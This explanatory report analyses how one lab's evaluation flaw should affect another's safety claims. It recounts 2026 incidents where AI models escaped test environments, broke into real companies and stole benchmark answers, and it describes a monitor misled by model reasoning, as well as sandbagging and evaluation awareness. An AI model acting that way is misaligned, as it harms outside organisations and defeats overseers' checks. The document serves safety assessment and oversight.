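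A recognisable test, by contrast, can affect other developers, because they may be using it too. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the style of a well-known 2024 study of deception, which featured an invented company called Jones Foods. The model's answer did not mention the study, but a tool that describes internal activity in words repeatedly produced the company's name and the month the study came out. Other developers' models were probably trained on text about the same study. If A shows that its model recognises a published scenario, B should assume that its own model may recognise it too, and should give little weight to good behaviour in that scenario until it has checked.

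B must also measure how often its own model suspects it is being tested. Companies with different training methods have found this awareness in their models, so B can no longer assume that its own model lacks it. Suppose B's safety case requires serious misbehaviour in fewer than 0.5% of runs, and its model misbehaved in two of 1,000. If the model voiced suspicion in 300 runs and both failures came from the other 700, excluding the suspicious runs gives a rate of 0.29%, and the claim holds. If a probe then finds suspicion in 700 runs, and both failures are among the remaining 300, the rate is 0.67% and the claim fails. B can't work out from A's figures which of these cases it is in.

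## What happened in 2026 when one disclosure sent other labs back to their records?

In July 2026, Anthropic was in B's position. OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test, and Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. By 18 September, four developers had confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems from a single supplier's test environment.

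The fault was mainly in *containment*, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. A model can get out without its score being wrong, so the case is better evidence of how a finding spreads between labs than of faulty scores.

### From OpenAI's disclosure to Google's

On 21 July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had escaped an isolated environment while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the benchmark's solutions from its database.

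Anthropic responded with a *look-back review*, a search of stored test records for a fault that testers did not know about when they ran the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. The review began on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding records in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the supplier, Irregular, and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

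Anthropic had taken about a day to find incidents going back to April. It could work this fast because it had kept a full record of each run, even in an environment another company had built.

Anthropic checked whether a model had ever got online from a test that should have been sealed, rather than looking only for the software flaw in OpenAI's report. The narrower search would probably have found nothing, because OpenAI's models had to break out of their environment, while Claude used an internet connection that was already open.

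The supplier, Irregular, notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, and OpenAI published an account on 4 August. Meta was next, and its statement, in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, but according to Fortune (2026), Meta confirmed the incident on 6 August, after the news site The Information reported it. Google was last, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

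| Developer | How it learned of its own case | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From its own records, by 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | 5 or 6 August, around the time of a press report |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, after a press report |

The late-July dates for Meta and Google come from Irregular's spokesperson, who told Axios that the company had notified all the relevant labs by then. The developers therefore heard within days, but the public did not learn of Google's case for about seven weeks. Google said its staff had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests.

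Other testers also checked their records. METR reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders.

### One environment, but how many scenarios?

All these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. A model that looked beyond its simulated target could therefore reach real systems and mistake them for part of the exercise.

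Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a medium-sized company's data. Irregular had invented a name for the company without realising that it matched a real web address. The instructions told the model where to find the simulated target, but in a few runs the model targeted the real site.

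OpenAI and Google both describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real one, which fits Irregular's account. One of Anthropic's incidents, in which four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, fits it too. But Anthropic says that its three July incidents each involved a different scenario, and it later found a fourth incident in another challenge from the same environment. Of Anthropic's four incidents, the matching name explains only the Opus 4.7 one, but all four involved the open connection.

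This affects how much another customer has to search. If B accepts Irregular's description, it might search only its runs of that one scenario. That search would have missed three of Anthropic's four incidents, so on Anthropic's evidence B should search everything it ran in the environment.

It is also unclear which part of the set-up was wrong. OpenAI and Meta blamed a misconfiguration, while Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Sabin's source said that such evaluations typically have internet access, and that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on how to run them. If so, the mistake may have been partly in the prompts. A tester who checked only that the network matched Irregular's design might have found nothing wrong, so testers have to compare the network with the prompt's description of it.

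Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary security monitoring was little help, because the records of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. Irregular also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, often with thousands of simulations.

At a rate that low, a developer can easily see no cases. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a developer with 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident. Four such developers together would have about an 86% chance. A shared supplier can spread one mistake to several labs but is also well placed to notice a problem that each lab would rarely see.

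A sound test can also become faulty after it is written if someone registers a web address that matches a fictional company in it. Irregular now plans to check names before each run as well as when it writes the scenario.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were about managing suppliers, not model capability, because they came from one misconfigured environment rather than four labs independently losing control of their models. This is right about containment, since a regulator who counted the four announcements as independent failures would overestimate how often test environments leak. But each company's model attacked a real system when it had the opportunity, so the announcements are separate evidence about the models' behaviour.

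A case at AISI that summer had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools and had named the networks they could attack, but had not explained how they were allowed to use the open internet. On 28 July, its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another lab's model. Sealing Irregular's environment would not have prevented these actions, and OpenAI treats the two cases as separate in its account.

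### What did the two searches find and miss?

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into real systems. Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

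To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR's independent investigation. One was a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem was about three months older than Anthropic had first reported. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

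The weak point was the choice of records. Even a reviewer that recognised every intrusion in the files it read would have missed this one if nobody had given it the right file. Developers who report a look-back review should therefore explain how they chose which runs to include, since even a review of 141,006 runs can leave out the ones that matter.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, over 3,400 times as many, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million records, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged records. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

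This is much better evidence that Anthropic has found the serious cases. But finding the four known incidents again was a fairly easy test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The result also does not rule out milder cases. A separate check of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations found several misconfigured environments that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

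AI reviewers can also be misled. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, designed mainly to catch sabotage, would have flagged the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the run by Claude Mythos 5, because that model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. The internal research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed that incident if the model had not described the harm. A developer searching its own records would do well to run the reviewer both with and without the model's reasoning.

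### An explanation that lasted six weeks

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) On this view, Claude attacked real systems because its prompt stated that it was offline, so it thought they were simulated. Anthropic also noted that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped when it realised its target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

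On 31 August, Anthropic gave more weight to the models' behaviour, and on 9 September it withdrew part of the July explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now thought Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and the models had been reckless.

Anthropic replayed the stored runs by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 one piece of evidence at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the runs themselves, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only about 1% of the time. The model could recognise a real system, but mostly did not during the task.

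Anthropic then edited the record just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was, or might be, from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A false belief therefore could not fully explain what it did. A flat statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from taking its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

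Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In about 69% of unedited replays, it interacted with the real site in some way. More evidence that the site was real did not change that rate, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behavior depended on what it was told about permission, so Anthropic's July explanation fitted it poorly too.

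The research model had also seemed to offer encouraging evidence that newer models were more careful, but one run could not show this. When Anthropic replayed the point at which the model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, but Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

These replays have their own weaknesses. The edited records do not perfectly reproduce the original situation, AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what those results meant. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment. The open connection let the models reach real systems, and the replays help explain why the models then attacked those systems.

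The dates, the three incidents and the open connection were all reported accurately, and other labs could use that information immediately. The explanation was less reliable. A lab that relied on it in August might have sealed its network and seen no reason to re-examine how its models behave. There is a good case for publishing the facts of an incident quickly, as long as the developer marks its account of the causes as provisional and says what further tests it plans.

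### Were the capability scores wrong?

The break-ins themselves probably had little effect on scores. The hidden information was in a simulated system, so breaking into a real company would not normally have solved the exercise. Anthropic's four incidents also involved only seven runs. In an evaluation of 1,000 runs, wrongly counting all seven as failures would lower the score by 0.7 percentage points.

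Open internet access may have mattered more in runs that harmed nobody. A model could have looked up a published solution or downloaded a useful tool, and either would raise its score. Anthropic searched for serious intrusions, so it did not measure this effect. An inflated score overstates a model's ability, which makes an argument that the model lacks a capability more cautious, but it could distort a comparison between a model that went online and one that didn't.

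Faulty targets are a bigger concern for an inability argument, because they lower scores. In the research model's exercise, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Any run still going when its target shut down could no longer be completed, whether or not the model then went online. Like a low token cap, this lowers scores most on the tasks that take longest. To correct the score, a developer would have to find every run that outlasted its target.

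The early version of Opus 4.6 also had an impossible task, because it had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable in principle before running it, partly because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

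OpenAI's Hugging Face incident affected scores more directly. Its models went to Hugging Face to steal solutions, so any pass that relied on a stolen solution was cheating. Fortune (2026) reports that some ExploitGym tasks may have been impossible, and that this appears to have led the models to cheat. Fixing broken tasks may therefore help with containment as well as measurement.

Yet the escape was strong evidence of ability, because the models had found unknown flaws and combined them to break into a real company. AISI's tests had already shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at long, multi-step attacks, and OpenAI concluded from the incident that this ability extended to real systems. The Irregular incidents were much weaker evidence. Irregular said that the real site in its scenario lacked several common protections, so most leading models could have broken into it.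 A lab that learns of such an incident therefore has to ask how hard the break-in was before it revises its view of what the model can do.

### What had the tests of behaviour missed?

The incidents did more damage to claims about behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

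Anthropic's earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5 shows another weakness. Its tests detected a difference between the versions but were too imprecise to show that it mattered. Only one version had practised on tasks where the right response was to accept that a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. After the incidents, Anthropic called this a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, training with a broader set of such tasks reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best.

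Anthropic has since built a simulated hacking exercise that can be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The improvement is large, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret because the AI system running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

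In these simulations, the model behaved worse when it believed nothing was real, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. The measured rate may therefore be too high for situations that the model knows are real. But a model that mistakes real systems for simulated ones could behave the same way in real ones, as Mythos 5 appears to have done. Testers therefore also need to measure how often a model makes that mistake.

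How much the incidents weaken a safety case depends on what it claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that unknown severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely, and uses the company's alignment assessment as one of four supporting arguments. It separately claims that the expected harm from severe misalignment in particular contexts is low, and the incidents bear more directly on this second claim. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they did, and it thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack a system. The safeguards on its public models would also have blocked the attacks. Both claims may still be true, but the tests behind them missed a serious problem and so support them less than they seemed to before July.

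Other developers' first explanations deserve the same caution. OpenAI said in August that its model had mistaken a real website for part of the simulation, much as Anthropic had said of Claude five days earlier. Sabin reports that Google's model stopped as soon as it realised it had reached real companies. Anthropic had said something similar about its research model, but that model carried on in 94.5% of replays. Google could find out how reliably Gemini stops by replaying its own runs from the same point.

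## How far should a finding at one lab lower confidence in another's claim?

When developer B hears of a fault at another lab, it can search its own records, as Anthropic did in July, but the search takes time and may not settle the matter. Until the matter is settled, B has a model in public use and a safety claim that depends on a test that may be flawed. B has to respond to A's finding, even though the finding doesn't prove that B's model is dangerous.

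### What has the finding damaged?

Safety engineers distinguish three kinds of defeater. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), explain them using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, for example that Tweety is a penguin. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that Tweety is a bat. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is true. For example, Tweety may belong to a species that flies but be too young to fly.

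Most evaluation flaws take away a developer's reason for thinking its model is safe, but the model may be safe anyway. Similarly, if someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, and Tweety turns out to be a bat, the argument fails but the conclusion is still true.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example, for a claim that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
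| Rebutting | The claim itself | The model breaks into a well-defended company |
| Undermining | The evidence | A fifth of the test's tasks fail correct work, so the score is wrong |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The score is right for a small token budget, but attackers can afford a larger one |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses a simpler division, between reasons to believe the opposite of a claim and reasons to doubt it. This distinction matters most to B, because the same finding can be the first kind of reason for one lab's claim and the second kind for another's. Suppose A reruns a test with a better scaffold and its model crosses the threshold. The result is a reason to believe the opposite of A's claim but only a reason to doubt B's, because nobody has yet tried the better scaffold on B's model.

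Doubt of this kind still matters under Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues follow in their 2025 paper on confidence. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the developer has the burden of proof and can't rely on the claim just because nobody has disproved it.

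*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its six reviewers built three detailed arguments against Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried to show only that the safety case had not justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause severe harm.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much confidence B should lose. Suppose that before testing, B thinks there is a 70% chance that its model is below a threshold. B then runs a test that clears 95% of models below the threshold and wrongly clears 10% of those above it. The test clears B's model.

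Imagine 1,000 models in this position. About 700 are below the threshold, and the test clears 665 of them. The other 300 are above it, and the test clears 30. Of the 695 models that the test clears, 665 are below the threshold, so B can be 95.7% confident. As a formula,

P(below | cleared) = (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.957.

Lab A now reports a flaw in its test. If B's test has the same flaw, it clears 60% of the models above the threshold instead of 10%, or 180 models instead of 30. Only 665 of the 845 cleared models are then below the threshold, so B's confidence falls to 78.7%.

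B may not know whether its test has the flaw. If there is a 50% chance that it does, the test would on average clear 35% of the models above the threshold, or 105 of them. B's confidence is then 665/770, or 86.4%. Its remaining doubt has roughly tripled, from 4.3% to 13.6%.

| Chance that A's flaw applies to B's test | B's confidence that its model is below the threshold | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
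| 0% | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| 25% | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 21.3% |

How serious this loss is depends on how much confidence B needs. If B needs 90%, it can accept up to about a 29% chance that the flaw applies. If it needs 95%, even a 4% chance is too high, because the original result only just met that standard.

A safety case also usually needs many claims to hold together. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven necessary components. If the components are independent, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the fragment. If A's finding cut confidence in one of the seven to 86.4%, confidence in the fragment would fall to about 83%.

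In this example, a flaw in the test can't lower B's confidence below its starting figure of 70%. Even a test that cleared dangerous models as often as safe ones would leave B at that figure. To go lower, B needs evidence about its own model or similar ones, which A's finding sometimes includes. If A's model turns out to be above the threshold, and B's model is of similar size and quality, B might reduce its starting figure from 70% to 50%. With an even chance that the flaw applies, B's confidence would then be 73.1%.

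### How far can B trust these numbers?

The percentages are invented, and B would struggle to find real ones. To learn how often dangerous models pass a test, B would need a set of models it already knew to be dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that the flaw doesn't change how often the test clears models below the threshold. With a flaw that lowers scores, the test might clear all 700 of them, but this would only raise the 78.7% to 79.5%.

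The example's more important assumption is that the flaw is equally likely in safe and dangerous models. This is reasonable for broken tasks, which are the same for every model, but probably wrong for sandbagging, because a model needs some ability to underperform convincingly. If dangerous models are more likely to have the flaw, B should lose more confidence than the table suggests.

Finally, the example treats the test result as simply pass or fail. A model that scored just under the threshold gets the same credit as one that scored close to zero, which is too much for the first and too little for the second.

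Many safety engineers distrust this kind of calculation. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used verbal grades in their main findings, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", instead of numerical estimates, because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

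B shouldn't put 86.4% in a system card, then. The example is more useful for comparisons, such as whether B would gain more by checking for the flaw or by running another test. It also separates how likely B is to have the flaw from how much damage the flaw would do if B had it, since people easily confuse the two.

### How likely is B to have the same flaw?

A finding most clearly applies to another lab's claim when both labs used the same test. If the flaw is in the tasks or the grader, and B used the same version, the chance that B's evaluation has the flaw too is close to 100%. The chance is lower if B used different settings. For example, a leak through an open internet connection doesn't affect a developer that ran the benchmark offline.

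A shared supplier is a weaker reason to lower confidence, but the same flaw can still affect tests with different names. Anthropic's four incidents came from different exercises in one supplier's environment. A shared method is a weaker reason still, because labs apply it differently. For example, OpenAI and SecureBio score refusals differently.

Some flaws depend on the model as well as the test. For these, B should check whether its model had the kind of training that caused the problem in A's. If A found that reinforcement learning on impossible tasks made its model more likely to treat tasks as possible tests, B needs to know how many impossible tasks were in its own training. The developer's name is a poor guide to whether a model has the flaw, since evaluation awareness varied even between OpenAI's own models.

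B can often check its settings and records to find out whether its evaluation has the same flaw, instead of estimating the chance. A regulator or a member of the public may know only that both labs reported a score on the same benchmark, so 50% might still be a fair estimate for them long after B knows the answer.

### How much damage would it do?

A flaw that inflates scores doesn't weaken lab B's argument that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the flaw lowers scores, whether it matters depends on the safety margin. Suppose B's model scored 20% and the threshold is 50%. The claim holds if better elicitation would raise the score by a factor of less than 2.5, so it would survive a doubling to 40% but not a tripling to 60%.

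Gains in earlier cases varied widely. AISI's two weeks of work on a scaffold added nearly 10 percentage points. A similar gain would raise B's model only to 30%. Turtayev and colleagues tripled the number of hacking exercises that GPT-4o solved, from 26 to 79.

B can't simply copy the size of A's improvement, because the result depends on how B measures it. In AISI's illustration, a larger token budget raises a model's score from 5% to 30%. Adding the same 25 points to B's 20% gives 45%, which is below the threshold. Multiplying B's score by six, the ratio of 30% to 5%, gives an impossible 120%. B could instead use the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the illustration these rise by a factor of about eight, and the same change in B's odds would take its score to about 67%, well over the threshold.

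None of these methods is right for every test, because a low score can increase several times over, while a high one is already near the maximum. If the methods disagree about whether B's model crosses the threshold, B's margin is too narrow to justify dismissing the finding, and B has to look at the tasks its model failed.

The developer also needs a good reason for where it sets the threshold. The external reviewers objected that Google DeepMind might have set its pass rate for one group of tests arbitrarily. A 30-point margin isn't very reassuring if the developer could just as easily have set the threshold at 25%.

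### When many tests count as one

Lab B might reply that its claim doesn't depend on one test. Other evidence can make up for a faulty result, but only if it doesn't have the same fault.

Google DeepMind's safety case shows how easily a developer can overcount its evidence. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming when used internally. To cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it. Google DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, and concluded that the model fell short. On this argument, a model that lacked either ability couldn't cause the harm, so the claim seems to hold even if the company is wrong about one of them.

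The reviewers found that the 16 tests provided much less evidence than their number suggests. In nine of the 11 awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the 11 amounted to about three distinct tests. A model could fail all nine configuration tests because it gave up too soon or was bad at using tools, even if it understood its situation.

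Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. Two others were weak evidence against the claim. Overall, the reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini couldn't do these particular tasks reliably, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

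All 16 tests also shared a weakness. A model that recognised the tests, or chose to fail them, could do badly at both stealth and awareness. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. If another lab showed that a similar model sandbagged on tests like these, both halves of the argument would be in doubt.

The doubts can also pass to a company that ran none of the tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp builds Google DeepMind's argument into its own safety case and inherits its defeaters, the reasons to doubt that argument. The paper lists 18 defeaters for the new case, 11 of them against the inability argument. One, rated high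 severity and still open, is that the claims about stealth and awareness rest on the same proxy evaluation method rather than on independent evaluations.

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this matters. Suppose B runs a second, equally accurate test, and its model passes that too. Assume that the two tests make their ordinary mistakes independently, but that if they share A's flaw, a dangerous model that passes one will also pass the other.

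| B's evidence | Confidence that the model is below the threshold |
|---|---|
| One test, with an even chance of the flaw | 86.4% |
| Two tests, with an even chance that both have the flaw | 87.3% |
| Two tests, where only the first could have the flaw | 98.4% |
| Two tests, neither of which has the flaw | 99.5% |

A second test with the same possible flaw adds less than one percentage point to confidence in the claim, while a test without it adds 12 points. Barrett and colleagues give the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given only the first piece, but unsurprising if the claim is true. If two tests share a flaw, a good result on the second is unsurprising after a good result on the first, whether or not the claim is true.

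Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. RobotCorp faces it again when it plans to check the agent's code with several automated tools. If the tools all miss the same faults, together they catch no more than one tool would. The RobotCorp paper adds that this could happen because the agent helped write the tools. An AI developer has a similar problem if it uses one model to grade all its tests. Tests aren't independent just because they have different names and subjects, so B has to ask what could make them all wrong at once.

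RobotCorp eventually responded by relying less on inability. Its revised safety case adds physical limits on the robots that don't depend on the code, and checks on code before it goes into a product. Many of the inherited defeaters would invalidate an argument based on inability alone, but they matter less to a case with these other protections. For the same reason, a finding at lab A should worry lab B less if B already has strong safeguards for a model that might be dangerous.

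This evidence is limited because RobotCorp is fictional, nobody has collected the data for its new safeguards, and the severity ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Stephen Barrett led both the review and the RobotCorp study, so the study isn't an independent check on the review. It is also unclear whether Google DeepMind used its safety case to make a deployment decision or meant it only as research. But anyone can check the most relevant part of the criticism, the overlap among the awareness tests, by reading the tests' descriptions.

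### Do models differ too much for findings to transfer?

If A finds broken tasks in a test that B also used, the finding applies to B's results too, because the flaw is in the test. B can't dismiss it on the grounds that A tested a different model, with different training and safeguards.

The objection is stronger for sandbagging and evaluation awareness, which vary a lot between models. But that doesn't justify ignoring the finding, because B's model might be more or less affected than A's, and B doesn't know which until it checks.

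Developers also sometimes apply good results from one model to another. According to the external reviewers' account of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model doesn't reach an alert threshold, the models the company develops before the next regular round of testing won't reach it either. That may be reasonable for closely related models. But a developer that accepts this reasoning can't also claim that models differ too much for a bad result on one to be evidence about another.

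The objection therefore justifies using a lower probability, but not zero. For a fault that depends heavily on training, B might start with a 10% chance that it applies instead of 50%. In the worked example, that lowers B's confidence only from 95.7% to 93.7%. B should then replace the guess with a result from its own model.

### Would any safety claim survive?

Another objection is that every test has flaws, so if each new flaw counted against everyone who used a similar test, developers could never rely on any result.

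Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can keep raising doubts forever, but in practice they stop when no further doubt is credible and record any they haven't resolved. In one example, about whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are clear, they identify six reasons for doubt and eliminate four. They write this as 4|6, which they read as "4 out of 6" but don't treat as a fraction or a probability. A new finding that applied to the keypad would add a seventh doubt, making it 4|7 until somebody resolved it, and the earlier work would still count.

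This method's weakness is that it counts a trivial doubt as much as a fatal one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for each defeater, the assumptions behind it, and how much it could damage the argument. According to the paper, this is especially important when a developer dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change.

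B can therefore dismiss A's finding if it has a good reason. For example, B might write that the flaw raises scores, or that its model was 30 points below the threshold and the flaw affects only 5% of the tasks. It can't just say that all tests are imperfect, because that is true whether a flaw is harmless or hides most of a model's ability.

Bayes' rule also implies that B should lower its confidence when a finding shows that its test is worse than it had assumed, not every time somebody points out that tests can go wrong. The worked example already allows for ordinary imperfections, since it assumes that the test wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models even before A publishes anything. If B had allowed for this particular flaw when it set its safety margin, A's finding might change nothing.

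These replies protect claims with wide margins and several independent kinds of evidence, but not claims that were only just strong enough or that depend entirely on tests with the same weakness. They also leave B to decide which doubts are credible, and B has a commercial reason to judge them in its own favor. The external reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had listed several important defeaters and concluded that its safety case would still hold in the near future, but had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

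The objection is hardest to answer for claims about catastrophic harm. The reviewers point out that safety-critical industries often must show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside. If B's only evidence for a claim that strong is test scores, the claim lacked enough support even before A found the flaw.

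## How soon must a claim be revised, and how soon should it be?

No law sets a fixed deadline for correcting a safety claim after someone finds a fault in the test behind it. The European Union's rules come closest, and under them a problem at one developer can create a duty for another.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks their models create. Most of these developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer justifies releasing a model in a *Model Report*, which it gives to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it releases the model.

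Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. B could write, for example, that its cyber claim fails if better elicitation raises the score by more than 15 points, or if an audit finds that over a tenth of the tasks reject correct work. It would then be clear whether a finding at lab A met either condition. If B writes only that "significant new evidence" would change its mind, it leaves the question of what counts as significant until the evidence arrives, when it has a product to protect.

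Under Measure 7.6, B must update its Model Report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". One example is a development that undermines the *external validity* of B's evaluations (how well they predict behaviour outside the test), as evaluation awareness does. Another is a material improvement in evaluation methods, such as a better scaffold at lab A. Broken tasks and contamination make a result wrong even within the test, so they fall under a broader example, any other reason to think the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

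Another ground for an update is a serious incident or near miss involving the developer's own model "or a similar model". A model is similar if the developer assumes, based on what it knows, that the model has materially similar abilities, tendencies and access to tools. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July, other signatories with comparable models arguably had grounds for an update before they found anything in their own records.

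A's finding can also affect how large B's safety margin must be. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to allow for under-elicitation and for the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If A shows that assessments like B's have often been wrong, a margin that looked adequate at release may now be too small.

The developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for it. The chapter gives no number, but it suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for testing most risks, so a month for new tests seems defensible. Six months would be hard to defend for a claim with a narrow margin.

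Separately, developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than an approved reference model. The routine update is a weak safeguard at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released new leading models in July, September and November 2026, and the six-monthly duty ends once a model is no longer among its developer's most capable, even if many people still use it. The duty to update an undermined justification continues after that point.

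Measure 7.7 gives a developer five business days from internal approval of an update to share it with the AI Office. Suppose B takes a week to decide that A's finding applies, four weeks to test, a week to approve the new report and another week to send it. The AI Office would receive the report seven weeks after A's publication, and B would probably have complied. A developer acting in good faith can sometimes take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

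Measure 4.2 covers the model itself. A developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It must also add protections and repeat the risk assessment. The measure has no deadline either. A weakened justification doesn't automatically make the risk unacceptable, so B still has to judge whether it is.

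The Code is much more precise about accidents than about faulty tests:

| Event | Time allowed |
|---|---|
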